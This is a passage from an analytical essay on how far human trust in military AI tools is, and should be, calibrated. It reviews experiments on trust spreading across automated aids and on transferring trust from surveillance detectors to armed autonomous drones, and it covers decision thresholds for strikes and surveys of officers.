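But good fit still depends on reliability. If a detector misses 20 of 50 launchers and nobody else is watching, no arrangement of the headquarters will reveal them. In the 1,000-alert example, the less accurate system left more mistakes even though its operators were much more vigilant. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that systems more prone to failure are typically safer because they keep people alert, but the example shows that this can't be a general rule.

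Pfaff may also draw too sharp a line between classification and prediction. Nobody can judge a single forecast that an enemy will "probably" move tonight, but a staff can record 100 forecasts made with 70 percent confidence and see whether about 70 come true. Some will be hard to score because the force acts on them, for example by blocking the road the enemy meant to use. Many others, such as forecasts of where a supply convoy will be tomorrow, would still be useful evidence of reliability.

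A larger problem is how to recognise good fit. A staff might find the software's explanations coherent and easy to act on even when they are wrong, as the chatbot group did with its answers. If commanders judge fit mainly by whether the system seems to make sense of the battlefield, they will again be measuring users' impressions, as a questionnaire does.

Pfaff's article reports no experiment on whether his measures predict better decisions, but an exercise could test this. Two staffs would receive the same software and sensor data, and one would organise its work around Pfaff's three kinds of fit. Halfway through, the exercise directors would secretly change the enemy's behaviour, for instance by moving the launchers from sheds into woods. They could then measure how long each staff took to notice, how many launchers it missed in the meantime, and whether the staff that had scored higher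 for fit adapted first.

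## Whether trust in one system carries over to another

An analyst usually works with several tools, which might include the launcher detector, a radio-signal classifier and a language model that summarises reports. If she catches the language model inventing a fact, she might doubt only its summaries, or she might start to doubt the detector as well. When her unit receives a new tool, she has to decide how far to trust it before she has seen it work.

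### One level of trust or several

Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, uses a car to explain the two possibilities. Suppose the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control. A driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features, even though they have worked properly.

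*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested whether people judge each automated aid separately or judge them all together. Its 36 participants kept a cursor on a moving target, which stood in for flying a drone, while they watched two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised them whether there was a fault, and they could follow or ignore the advice. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall estimate, so an unreliable aid reduced their trust in a reliable one.

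A single estimate can also make people trust the bad aid too much. If one aid is right 70 percent of the time and the rest are always right, a person who trusts every aid at the group's simple average accuracy will expect the bad aid to be right more than 70 percent of the time.

| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Too little trust in each perfect aid | Too much trust in the faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
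| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96% | 4 points | 26 points |

With eight aids, the person trusts the perfect ones about the right amount, but also trusts the faulty one almost completely. People may not simply average across the aids, and a failure that annoys them could count for more than its share. But if they do something close to averaging, an analyst with many tools is in more danger from overlooking the bad one than from doubting the good ones.

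### More gauges and more feedback

In Keller and Rice's experiment, the unreliable aid was half of the system, so it might have been hard to ignore. Rice and Geels repeated the test in 2010 with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. They also dropped the flying task and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids.

In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70 or 100 percent reliable, and tested the effect of giving people information and feedback about the aids. Both improved performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Showing analysts how their unit's tools have performed might therefore help them make better decisions without fully separating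 their trust in one tool from their trust in another.

In the largest version of the experiment in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), there were eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed real failures. The experiment separately measured compliance, which is acting when an aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which here means leaving a gauge alone when its aid raises none. Both kinds of error made people use the seven perfect aids less, and false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. A launcher detector that raises false alarms could therefore make an analyst slower to respond to a good radio classifier and more inclined to double-check the classifier when it reports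 nothing.

### How large the loss is

Rice and colleagues measured the loss of trust in two online studies. In the first, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight, and one group read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screens. Whether people had read about the failure accounted for 37 percent of the variation in their average ratings. In the second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and whether the low-fuel light was faulty accounted for 33 percent of the variation.

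These effects are large, but they overstate how far distrust spread, because the averages include the device that failed. If trust in the masks had fallen by four points and trust in the other four systems had not changed, the average would still have dropped by 0.8. Rice and colleagues report that trust in the other devices fell too. But the drop differed significantly between devices, which would not happen if people had a single level of trust for the whole aircraft. The result seems to fall between the two hypotheses.

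The passengers may also have been reasoning well, because masks that drop by accident suggest that the airline maintains its aircraft badly, which is a reason to worry about the landing gear. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, slides from a later study of drones, Mator and Piper call component-specific trust ideal because an unrelated system's performance would not bias it. This is right for aids that fail for unrelated reasons, but military tools often share a supplier, a sensor or a set of training images.

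Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a supplier's tools are each right 95 percent of the time or each right 75 percent of the time. She expects its launcher detector to be right 85 percent of the time. Then the supplier's radio classifier gets its first signal wrong. That mistake is five times as likely if the tools are 75 percent accurate as if they are 95 percent accurate, so she should now expect the detector to be right only 78 percent of the time, even though the detector itself has made no mistake. But if she had already seen the detector get 20 alerts right in a row, the classifier's mistake should lower her estimate only from 94.8 to 94.2 percent. Distrusting one tool because another failed is sensible when she knows little about the first tool, but mostly a mistake when she knows it well. The participants at the gauges had some experience of the perfect aids, so their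 distrust is harder to defend than the passengers'.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Air Force Research Laboratory scientist Joseph Lyons and his colleagues looked for the same effect in experienced fighter pilots. Thirteen pilots, some of them retired, used a realistic cockpit simulator, according to Dolan (2024) in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

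Mator and Piper describe an experiment in which each pilot flew six missions with four drones. Every drone worked perfectly in two of the missions, but in the other four, one drone lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the lag within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike a high-value target on the ground, then rated trust and mental workload.

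The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it did increase their workload, presumably because they had to monitor it. The researchers had also given the drones different names, SNAKE and LION, and suggested that the two types had different capabilities, to see if this helped pilots judge them separately, but it made no detectable difference.

The ratings are better evidence here than the choice of drone. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four drones would still have had to pick one, and would sensibly have avoided the one that had lagged. A pilot who had lost trust only in the lagging drone would also have avoided it.

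### Why the pilots' results differ

With a sample of 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty drone in the formation would detect a drop of half a standard deviation only about four times in ten. It would almost certainly detect a drop of one and a half standard deviations, roughly equivalent to the 37 percent figure from the oxygen-mask study. So the pilots probably did not lose that much trust, but they may have lost some. Dolan quotes Lyons himself warning readers not to rely on one study with a small sample.

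The fault was also mild. Once in a mission, a drone briefly drifted out of formation and then corrected itself, whereas the faulty gauge aids were wrong three times in ten. The pilots always knew which drone had lagged, because they either saw it or were told, but a person watching eight gauges has to remember which aid gave the bad advice.

The effect seems to be able to occur with drones too. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) asked participants to monitor two drones flying to a destination while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. A drone with low reliability led participants to trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. The faulty drones were 60 or 90 percent reliable, and participants had more than one job to do, so the conditions were closer to those in the gauge experiments than to those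 in the simulator.

The remaining explanation, which Dolan favours, is expertise. Fighter pilots spend their careers judging individual aircraft and wingmen, so they might naturally blame one drone rather than the whole formation. But no novices flew the simulator missions and no pilots monitored the gauges, so nobody can separate the effect of the pilots' expertise from that of the easier task.

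The pilots' attitude to failure could matter as much as their skill. Rice and colleagues tested whether a dozen characteristics, including age, income, education and familiarity with automation, predicted who lost trust in the devices that had not failed. The only one that did so in both studies was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the flight study and 18 percent in the car study, although people answered this question just after reading about a failure, which may have influenced their answers. Mator and Piper planned to measure something similar in the pilots, with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." Somebody who has flown for 20 years with equipment that sometimes breaks may react calmly to a lagging drone.

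On this evidence, the mildness of the fault seems at least as good an explanation as the pilots' experience. An experiment could settle the question by giving pilots and novices both tasks and making the faulty drone wrong as often as the faulty gauge.

### Trust that depends on the task

Neither hypothesis predicts how someone will treat a tool that does a new job. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* that people transfer trust from one task to another according to how similar the tasks seem.

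The participants were 32 people, with an average age of 24, recruited through an online advertisement and flyers on a university campus. They saw a real robot pick up objects and move around a mock apartment, and a simulated self-driving car handle junctions and park. They rated how much they trusted each machine to do three tasks, using a seven-point scale. They then watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated their trust in it for the original three tasks again.

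After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for another task of the same kind differed from their trust in it for the watched task by only 0.28 points on average. For a task of a different kind, the gap was 1.78 points. People who had seen it pick up a bottle expected it to pick up a can, but were much less sure that it could follow a person around. Their trust in the robot for the other kind of task also changed a little, so some of the effect carried over.

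Trust also carried over more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the other way. After people watched the car succeed at a task, their trust in that task differed from their trust in an easier one by 1.25 points, and from their trust in a harder one by 2.43 points. After they watched it fail, distrust appeared to carry over more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

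Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot correlated very closely with people's trust in it to do tasks like those they had watched (0.93 to 0.94), but much less with their trust in it to do other kinds of task (0.5 to 0.6). An armed force that asks analysts how much they trust "the system" will mainly learn how much they trust the functions they use most.

### How the similarity model works

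Soh and colleagues turned these findings into a model with two inputs: a short description of each task in words, and whether the robot succeeded or failed at the tasks the person had watched. The software represents each description as 50 numbers, which it gets by averaging standard values for the words. Words that people use in similar ways have similar values. The model then squeezes the 50 numbers into a position on a three-dimensional map. It learns the map from participants' ratings, so that tasks lie close together if trust passes easily between them. If *d* is the distance between two tasks on the map, then

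similarity = *e*^(−*d*²)

Two tasks at the same point have a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to about 0.02 at a distance of 2.

The model assumes that a person has an estimate of the robot's ability at every point on the map, with some uncertainty about it. When the robot succeeds at a task, the model uses Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence) to raise the estimate most at that task's point and less at points farther away. A failure lowers the estimate in the same way. Trust in the robot for any task is the chance of success implied by the current estimate. To account for difficulty, the model starts with a few imaginary past successes and failures, which give hard tasks a lower starting estimate that later successes have to overcome.

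Another version replaces Bayes' rule with a neural network that learns from the data how people revise their trust. A hybrid keeps Bayes' rule and adds a learned correction. Soh and colleagues tested the models on held-out participants and, separately, on held-out tasks. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
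|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One changing level of trust for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Similarity, with Bayes' rule | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Similarity, hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The second row is in effect the system-wide hypothesis. The hybrid model's errors were 13 to 27 percent smaller, so allowing for similarity helped, most of all for new tasks. Its typical error was still about one step on the seven-point scale. The hybrid also did better than plain Bayesian updating, which suggests that people do not revise their trust exactly according to Bayes' rule.

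The model measures the similarity of tasks by the words that describe them, which can make its predictions badly wrong. After examples in which the robot drove round obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted a trust of 0.61 for picking up a banana, which seems reasonable, and 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". People would not make that mistake, but they could make a similar one about military tasks. "Find launchers in drone video" and "find launchers in radar images" sound almost the same, though a detector that is good at one may be useless at the other.

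### A worked example

A much simpler rule than Soh and colleagues' keeps the main idea:

predicted trust = baseline + similarity × (learned trust − baseline)

Suppose the analyst would give any unfamiliar tool a trust of 0.50. After ten successes, her trust in the launcher detector has risen to 0.86. Her unit now receives software that looks for small boats, and she sees a similarity of 0.3 between the two jobs. Her trust in the boat detector before its first alert would be

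0.50 + 0.3 × (0.86 − 0.50) = 0.61

If the new tool looked for launchers in a neighbouring valley and the similarity were 0.9, her trust would start at 0.82. Her colleague, whose trust in the launcher detector fell to 0.29 after a single false alert, would start at 0.44 with the boat detector. Both analysts would then revise these starting values as they used the new tool.

The simple rule leaves out how difficult the new task is. The analyst's trust would probably start below 0.61 if she thinks boats are harder to find than launchers, and above 0.61 if she thinks they are easier.

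Both versions depend on how similar the tools seem to the analyst, not on how well the new one works, and the analyst could judge similarity by the wrong features. Two detectors may seem alike because they share a map, a login and the same yellow boxes, even if different companies trained them on different images. Analysts may also fail to notice that two different-looking detectors run the same model and make the same mistakes. A unit could help by telling analysts what a new tool has in common with their old ones, such as its training data, its sensor and the terrain where it was tested.

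### Judging ability and aims separately

A user who trusts a tool's ability to do a job still has to judge whether it is set up to do the job the way they want. Researchers call this second judgement one of intention, which for software means the goals and preferences its designers gave it. Two launcher detectors with the same model but different thresholds would differ in intention.

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) studied judgements of capability and intention with 400 online participants and a simulated drone. In each round the drone chose between two places, for instance one with more targets but worse weather than the other. Participants could let it choose or give up points to take control. The drones varied in how well they worked in bad weather and, separately, in whether they tended to choose risky options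 with large rewards or safe ones. Half the participants believed that another person was making the choices.

All participants began with five rounds of searching for targets and saw the results. They then moved on to making maps and fighting fires, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same ability as searching, taking photographs in various weather conditions, but involved a choice between accuracy and coverage instead of a choice about risk. Firefighting required a different ability but involved the same attitude to risk as searching.

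Among the 200 participants who believed they were working with a robot, judgements of the drone's ability and of its appetite for risk carried over to new tasks somewhat separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of ability changed by 0.14 on average between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Ratings of appetite for risk changed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for firefighting. Each judgement was therefore more stable for the task to which it was more relevant, which was mapping for ability and firefighting for risk. The differences are statistically significant but small, especially for ability.

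Both judgements also affected whether people let the drone choose, and the effect of its perceived attitude to risk depended on their own. When the drone seemed 10 points more willing to take risks on a 100-point scale, the odds of leaving it in control were about 16 percent lower among participants who preferred the safer option and about 24 percent higher among those who preferred the riskier one. A model based only on people's overall trust in the drone predicted their decisions clearly worse than one that also included its perceived ability and attitude to risk.

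In another mismatch between reported trust and behaviour, people who thought a human was choosing reported more trust than those who thought a robot was choosing, but they did not hand over control significantly more often.

The watchstander's false report on the aircraft carrier seems to have come from misunderstanding what the software's output was meant to convey. The software showed worst cases, and the watchstander took one for an identification. Training that covered only the software's accuracy would not have prevented this. An analyst who moves to a new tool needs to know which kinds of error its designers preferred, as well as how many errors it makes.

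### Short sessions and small stakes

Most of these participants had little to lose. Xie and colleagues paid people $3 for half an hour and offered those with high scores a chance to win $10 more. The passengers and drivers only imagined the failures. Soh and colleagues kept the robot from failing catastrophically so that people would not stop trusting it altogether. In the pilots' simulator, the faulty drone merely fell behind. A mistake that kills somebody might spread distrust much further than any of these experiments suggest, even among people who normally judge each tool on its own record.

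Trust may carry over less between tools as an analyst gains experience with each one. Soh's participants rated the robot after seeing it do two tasks, so they had little to go on except similarity. An analyst who uses three tools every day for a year has a long record for each, and should rely less on one to judge another, provided she learns how often each was right. Soh and colleagues raise this as an open problem, since their participants saw every success and failure, whereas people working with a machine often do not. An analyst who seldom learns about missed launchers may go on judging the detector partly by how well another tool on her screen writes summaries.

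Armed forces could study this without an experiment. When the Pentagon replaces the language model inside Maven, analysts will have a new summary tool alongside unchanged detectors. The platform's logs from before and after the switch could show how often analysts open the original video before accepting a detection. If they check the detectors more often after catching a few mistakes in the new summaries, and the detectors are no less accurate than before, distrust has spread from one tool to another among working analysts.

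## Whether trust earned in surveillance extends to weapons

A unit might spend a year using the launcher-detection software to decide where to point its drone's camera. The analysts learn how the software behaves and rely on its alerts. A supplier might then offer the commander a version that sends the same alerts to an armed drone, which attacks without waiting for approval.

People who trusted a system to steer cameras might also trust a new version that chooses targets, and a psychology experiment could test whether they do. Whether the new version deserves their trust is a separate question, which depends on how much a year of steering cameras can reveal about choosing targets.

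### The case for extending trust step by step

Surveillance and weapons systems would share much of their software. A detector that finds launchers in rain and dust when it steers a camera should find them equally well when a missile strike follows. Operators would already know the map, the labels and some of the conditions in which the detector fails. A force that ignored this experience might end up using its least familiar software in its most dangerous role.

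Officials make similar arguments, though often about autonomy in general. Rear Admiral Stephen Tedford, who ran the U.S. Navy's programmes for unmanned aviation and strike weapons, told a conference in April 2023 that trust in autonomy would let the Navy "make the move to truly artificial intelligence", according to the magazine Seapower. His example was in-flight refuelling, where a pilot would fly close to the tanker and let the system take over. This is demanding, but the pilot knows within moments whether it has worked, and the system does not have to decide whom to attack.

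*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, calls trust in AI that processes sensor data a necessary step towards letting autonomous systems operate alongside people. Trust in AI that supports operational decisions would then depend on both of these kinds of trust. Mayer expects the risks of misplaced trust to grow with each step. Trust at one step may not be enough for the next, however. Soldiers are unlikely to trust a machine to attack a tank if they doubt it can recognise one, but even if they trust its recognition, they may have good reasons to keep the decision to attack for themselves.

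Project Agincourt is a Pentagon effort to adopt autonomous systems faster. In an October 2026 letter about it, officials Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat performance is usually better evidence than a demonstration, as long as evaluators look at performance in the role the system will have.

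### How the Predator came to carry missiles

The Predator drone is the best-known surveillance platform that later carried weapons. American crews flew it unarmed over Bosnia in 1995, and by 2001 the U.S. Air Force had years of experience with the aircraft, its camera and its control links. Those flights could not show whether such a light aircraft could withstand launching a missile, so engineers tested that separately early that year. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October. The Air Force later redesignated the aircraft from RQ-1 (R for reconnaissance) to MQ-1 (M for multi-role).

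This is a good precedent for putting a new payload on a proven aircraft, but a much weaker one for giving a proven detector the authority to attack, because a crew still watched the Predator's video and decided when to fire. Humans also make the targeting decisions for its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, although it can fly on autopilot and adjust its height and speed (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*).

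Some troops trusted armed drones less than other aircraft, even though human crews controlled the drones. According to the Modern War Institute, a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that the people who coordinate air support for ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. If the study is right, about 16 years of armed drone operations had not made troops as comfortable with drones as with crewed aircraft in the most dangerous situations.

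### What changes when an alert leads to a strike

Software that steers a camera only has to find something worth a closer look, but choosing a target also requires a person or system to establish what the object is, whether the force may lawfully attack it, and who is nearby. A detector used for a year to find vehicles has no track record in judging whether an attack is lawful or who is nearby.

Mistakes are also harder to undo with weapons than with surveillance. An operator who points a camera at the wrong shed can turn it back a minute later, but nobody can reverse a strike. There may also be less time to correct a mistake when a launcher is about to fire than when an analyst is only watching it.

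When a surveillance system mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the next few seconds of video often reveal the error. Mistakes can be harder to confirm after a strike, because the wreckage may not show what the vehicle was carrying or who was in it. These questions can stay in dispute for years, as they have for the 2019 strike near al-Baghdadi's compound. Developers may therefore learn less from a weapon's mistakes than from a surveillance system's, even though the weapon's mistakes do more harm.

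The analysts may also deserve some of the credit for the system's good record. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the detector raised 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the analysts accept all the correct alerts and reject 95 of the false ones, 45 of the 50 vehicles they report will be launchers. To the commander, the system appears to be right 90 percent of the time. An armed drone that acted on the same alerts without the analysts would be right only 31 percent of the time.

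An enemy also has more to gain by deceiving an armed drone than a surveillance drone, because a decoy can waste a missile or draw it towards civilians or friendly troops instead of just wasting flying time. In a letter about the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly-fire incidents, because these could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace.

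The force could still use the detection rates it measured in rain and dust, as long as the armed version uses the same sensor in similar conditions, but it would need new evidence for everything that happens after detection.

### How sure a commander needs to be

The difference in stakes can be put into a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right. Acting on a wrong alert has one cost, and failing to act on a right one has another, the cost of a missed chance. The expected costs are then:

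- Acting = (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong act
- Not acting = *p* × cost of a missed chance

Acting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of a wrong act ÷ (cost of a wrong act + cost of a missed chance)

The table applies this to an alert that is 31 percent likely to be right. The costs are illustrative, and only their ratio matters.

| Action | Cost of a wrong act | Cost of a missed chance | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
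|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second look | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Strike | 50 | 1 | 98% | 34.5 | 0.31 |

When about three alerts in ten are right, an alert easily justifies a second look but falls far short of justifying a strike. An analyst who sends the drone to check every alert is therefore using the software well. She can safely apply her estimate of its accuracy to the armed version if the conditions are the same, but she can't safely keep her habit of acting on every alert. Even someone with perfectly calibrated trust could make a disastrous mistake by following the same routine once acting on an alert means a strike.

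Independent evidence could raise the alert's probability to the 98 percent threshold, but it would have to be strong. The threshold corresponds to odds of 50 to 1, and the alert's odds are only 45 to 100, so the evidence would have to multiply them by about 111. The radio signal in the earlier fusion example would multiply them by 4, raising the probability from 31 to 64 percent. If the detector were set to its high threshold, where 78 percent of alerts are right, the same signal would raise the probability to 93 percent.

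The threshold also depends heavily on how bad a missed chance is compared with a wrongful strike. If the launcher is about to fire at friendly troops, the two could be equally bad, and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If a missed chance were four times as bad, the threshold would be 20 percent. A sufficiently frightened commander could therefore use the formula to justify an attack on weak evidence. The law of armed conflict separately requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The formula also leaves out alternatives to striking and doing nothing, such as moving the troops or asking another aircraft to look.

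### Whether predictability is enough

Some researchers doubt that even well-established reliability would give soldiers enough reason to trust a weapon. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust, which is knowing what something will do, from thick trust, which is knowing why someone acts as they do. Thin trust is enough for ordinary equipment such as a vehicle, which only has to be predictable and reliable in known conditions. Thick trust lets a person expect sensible behaviour in a new situation. Soldiers need it in each other because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

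Roff and Danks have a demanding kind of autonomous weapon in mind, one that also recognises changes in its surroundings and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. Their argument against trusting it has two parts:

- The weapon can adapt to new situations and do new things in familiar ones, so soldiers will struggle to predict what it will do.
- Soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts, because it has no human beliefs or desires, and human ideas about reasons may not apply to it.

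Soldiers would therefore have too little basis for either kind of trust. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy paradoxically means less trust.

The first part is strong, but a force can reduce the problem by restricting where and when it uses the weapon. It might allow the armed drone to attack only one type of vehicle, in one empty valley, for one hour. Thin trust could be enough for a weapon used only in conditions its testers have covered. Many simpler weapons that select and engage targets, such as a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, cannot make the wider plans that Roff and Danks describe.

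But a weapon can be unpredictable even if it cannot plan. Snow tripled the launcher detector's false alarms, although the detector had no ability to plan. Unfamiliar conditions seem to be the more basic problem, and the ability to plan adds to it because testers must also consider situations the weapon creates for itself.

Testing for rare errors takes a lot of evidence, even in familiar conditions. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon makes a wrongful attack in fewer than one use in 1,000, a force would need about 3,000 independent uses in a row without a wrongful attack. A year of surveillance could easily provide 3,000 detections, but it would include no decisions to attack.

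The second part of the argument is less convincing. Knowing why a person acts does not guarantee good behaviour, and soldiers who trusted each other completely have still fired on the wrong people. Operators benefit from knowing why a machine acts mainly because it helps them predict where the machine will fail. Thick trust in a weapon might then be a better-informed kind of prediction, and need not resemble friendship between soldiers.

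Two of the remedies that Roff and Danks suggest fit this reading. One is a specialist who works with the weapon as a handler works with a military dog. A good handler can predict a dog's behaviour in many settings without sharing its reasons. Another is to train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. (They also propose changing development and purchasing so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses, and think all three changes may be necessary.)

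Surveillance flights could serve as low-stakes missions if the force designed them for that purpose. An unarmed drone could run the armed version's software and record each attack the software would have made, with the evidence and the time. Reviewers could then check those choices against later information. This would produce a record of target selection, which ordinary surveillance does not, but it would not show how the enemy and the operators behave when the missiles are real.

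### What officers trust AI to do

Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College asked whether officers distinguish between these roles. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes his experiment, in which officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read about a large war in which the U.S. Army adopts a new AI technology against a powerful adversary. He ran the survey in October 2023 and published the full results in January 2026.

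The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to estimate how much each one matters. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and the number of civilian casualties. For each of nine scenarios, officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

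| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Highest civilian casualties instead of lowest | −0.31 |

Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, but only by about a quarter of a step on the original five-point scale. The result for protection is weaker still and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Precision mattered more. If these effects simply add up, officers would trust a highly precise strike system slightly more than a moderately precise surveillance system. A convincing claim about accuracy could therefore outweigh their caution about weapons.

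Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12. But officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with humans, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems that had no accountable human. If he meant the probability that a target is correct, and was weighing expected harms, he considered a wrongful strike at least 19 times as bad as a missed chance to strike.

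The results are only indirect evidence about analysts and drone crews. Lushenko presents them as showing what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, such as those during an escalating crisis, but in an article for the Modern War Institute he uses the same survey as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield. He argues that similar considerations probably apply at every level. That is plausible, but a senior officer considering a technology's overall results has a different task from a sensor operator who sees a label on the screen and has a few seconds to decide.

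No officer in the experiment used a system for surveillance and then received an armed version of it, so the ratings cannot show how such experience would have affected officers' trust. The sample was also small, at nearly 100 officers, and did not represent the whole military.

Lushenko surveyed about 500 officer cadets at civilian universities the following month. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is a concern because some of these cadets may soon command the people who use such systems. However, the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice less often than the public did, so survey attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

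Trust may not decide whether a force adopts a weapon. In another October 2023 experiment at the war colleges, Lushenko varied whether AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines oversaw it. Officers trusted AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight 18.8 percent less than AI in a baseline scenario that mentioned neither feature. Their support for AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5 percent higher than in the baseline, and significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko thinks they expected such systems to shorten the time between finding and attacking a target. If so, a decision to arm a surveillance drone would not prove that the officers who made it trusted its AI.

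According to Lushenko, his 2024 study with Robert Sparrow also found that service members did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. He adds that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which is another reason to be careful about applying their answers about one to the other.

### Simulated killing and live drones

People may defer to a machine in the moment even if they would express doubts in a survey. In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave volunteers control of a simulated armed drone. The volunteers briefly saw a series of images with symbols that marked enemies and civilians, then saw one image without its symbol and had to decide from memory whether it showed an enemy and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. Although the robot disagreed at random, the volunteers reversed their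 decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, which made them substantially less accurate.

This is troubling evidence of overtrust in decisions to kill, but the volunteers had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. The Australian trainee officers could watch the approaching stranger for themselves, and they made no detectable use of the software's labels. Overtrust may be most likely when operators have little evidence of their own. An officer who must approve a target nomination without seeing the original video is in much the same position as Holbrook's volunteers.

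The U.S. Army has studied soldiers with more realistic equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation with Carnegie Mellon University. As part of the center's work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). The events ranged from a tabletop exercise to live firing, and the equipment included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

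The researchers, who worked at an Army weapons laboratory, thought existing trust questionnaires were too general for weapons in battle. They wrote new questions that asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire, avoiding attacks on friendly troops and carrying out orders to kill. They found four underlying factors in the answers. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier, but the fourth made little sense. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

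The live tests had more basic problems. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets, in three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with an armed robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Soldiers' trust in such a weapon will depend on whether it works as well as on how it chooses targets.

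A three-week exercise with simulated munitions may be the most useful part of the paper for judging whether trust in surveillance extends to weapons. Eleven members of a platoon completed trust questionnaires before and after training with an armed drone, and again after missions at platoon and company level. Their answers could show how trust changes through use, but the team was still analysing its data when it published the paper.

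A similar exercise could test whether trust carries over from surveillance. Half the soldiers, chosen at random, could use the drone for surveillance for several weeks while the other half trained on a different system. Both groups would then use an armed version of the drone in a simulator, and the drone would sometimes select a wrong target. If the surveillance group stopped fewer of the wrong attacks, their experience would have made them too trusting. The experience would have helped if they stopped more because they had learned where the detector fails.

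### The Vincennes and the Patriot

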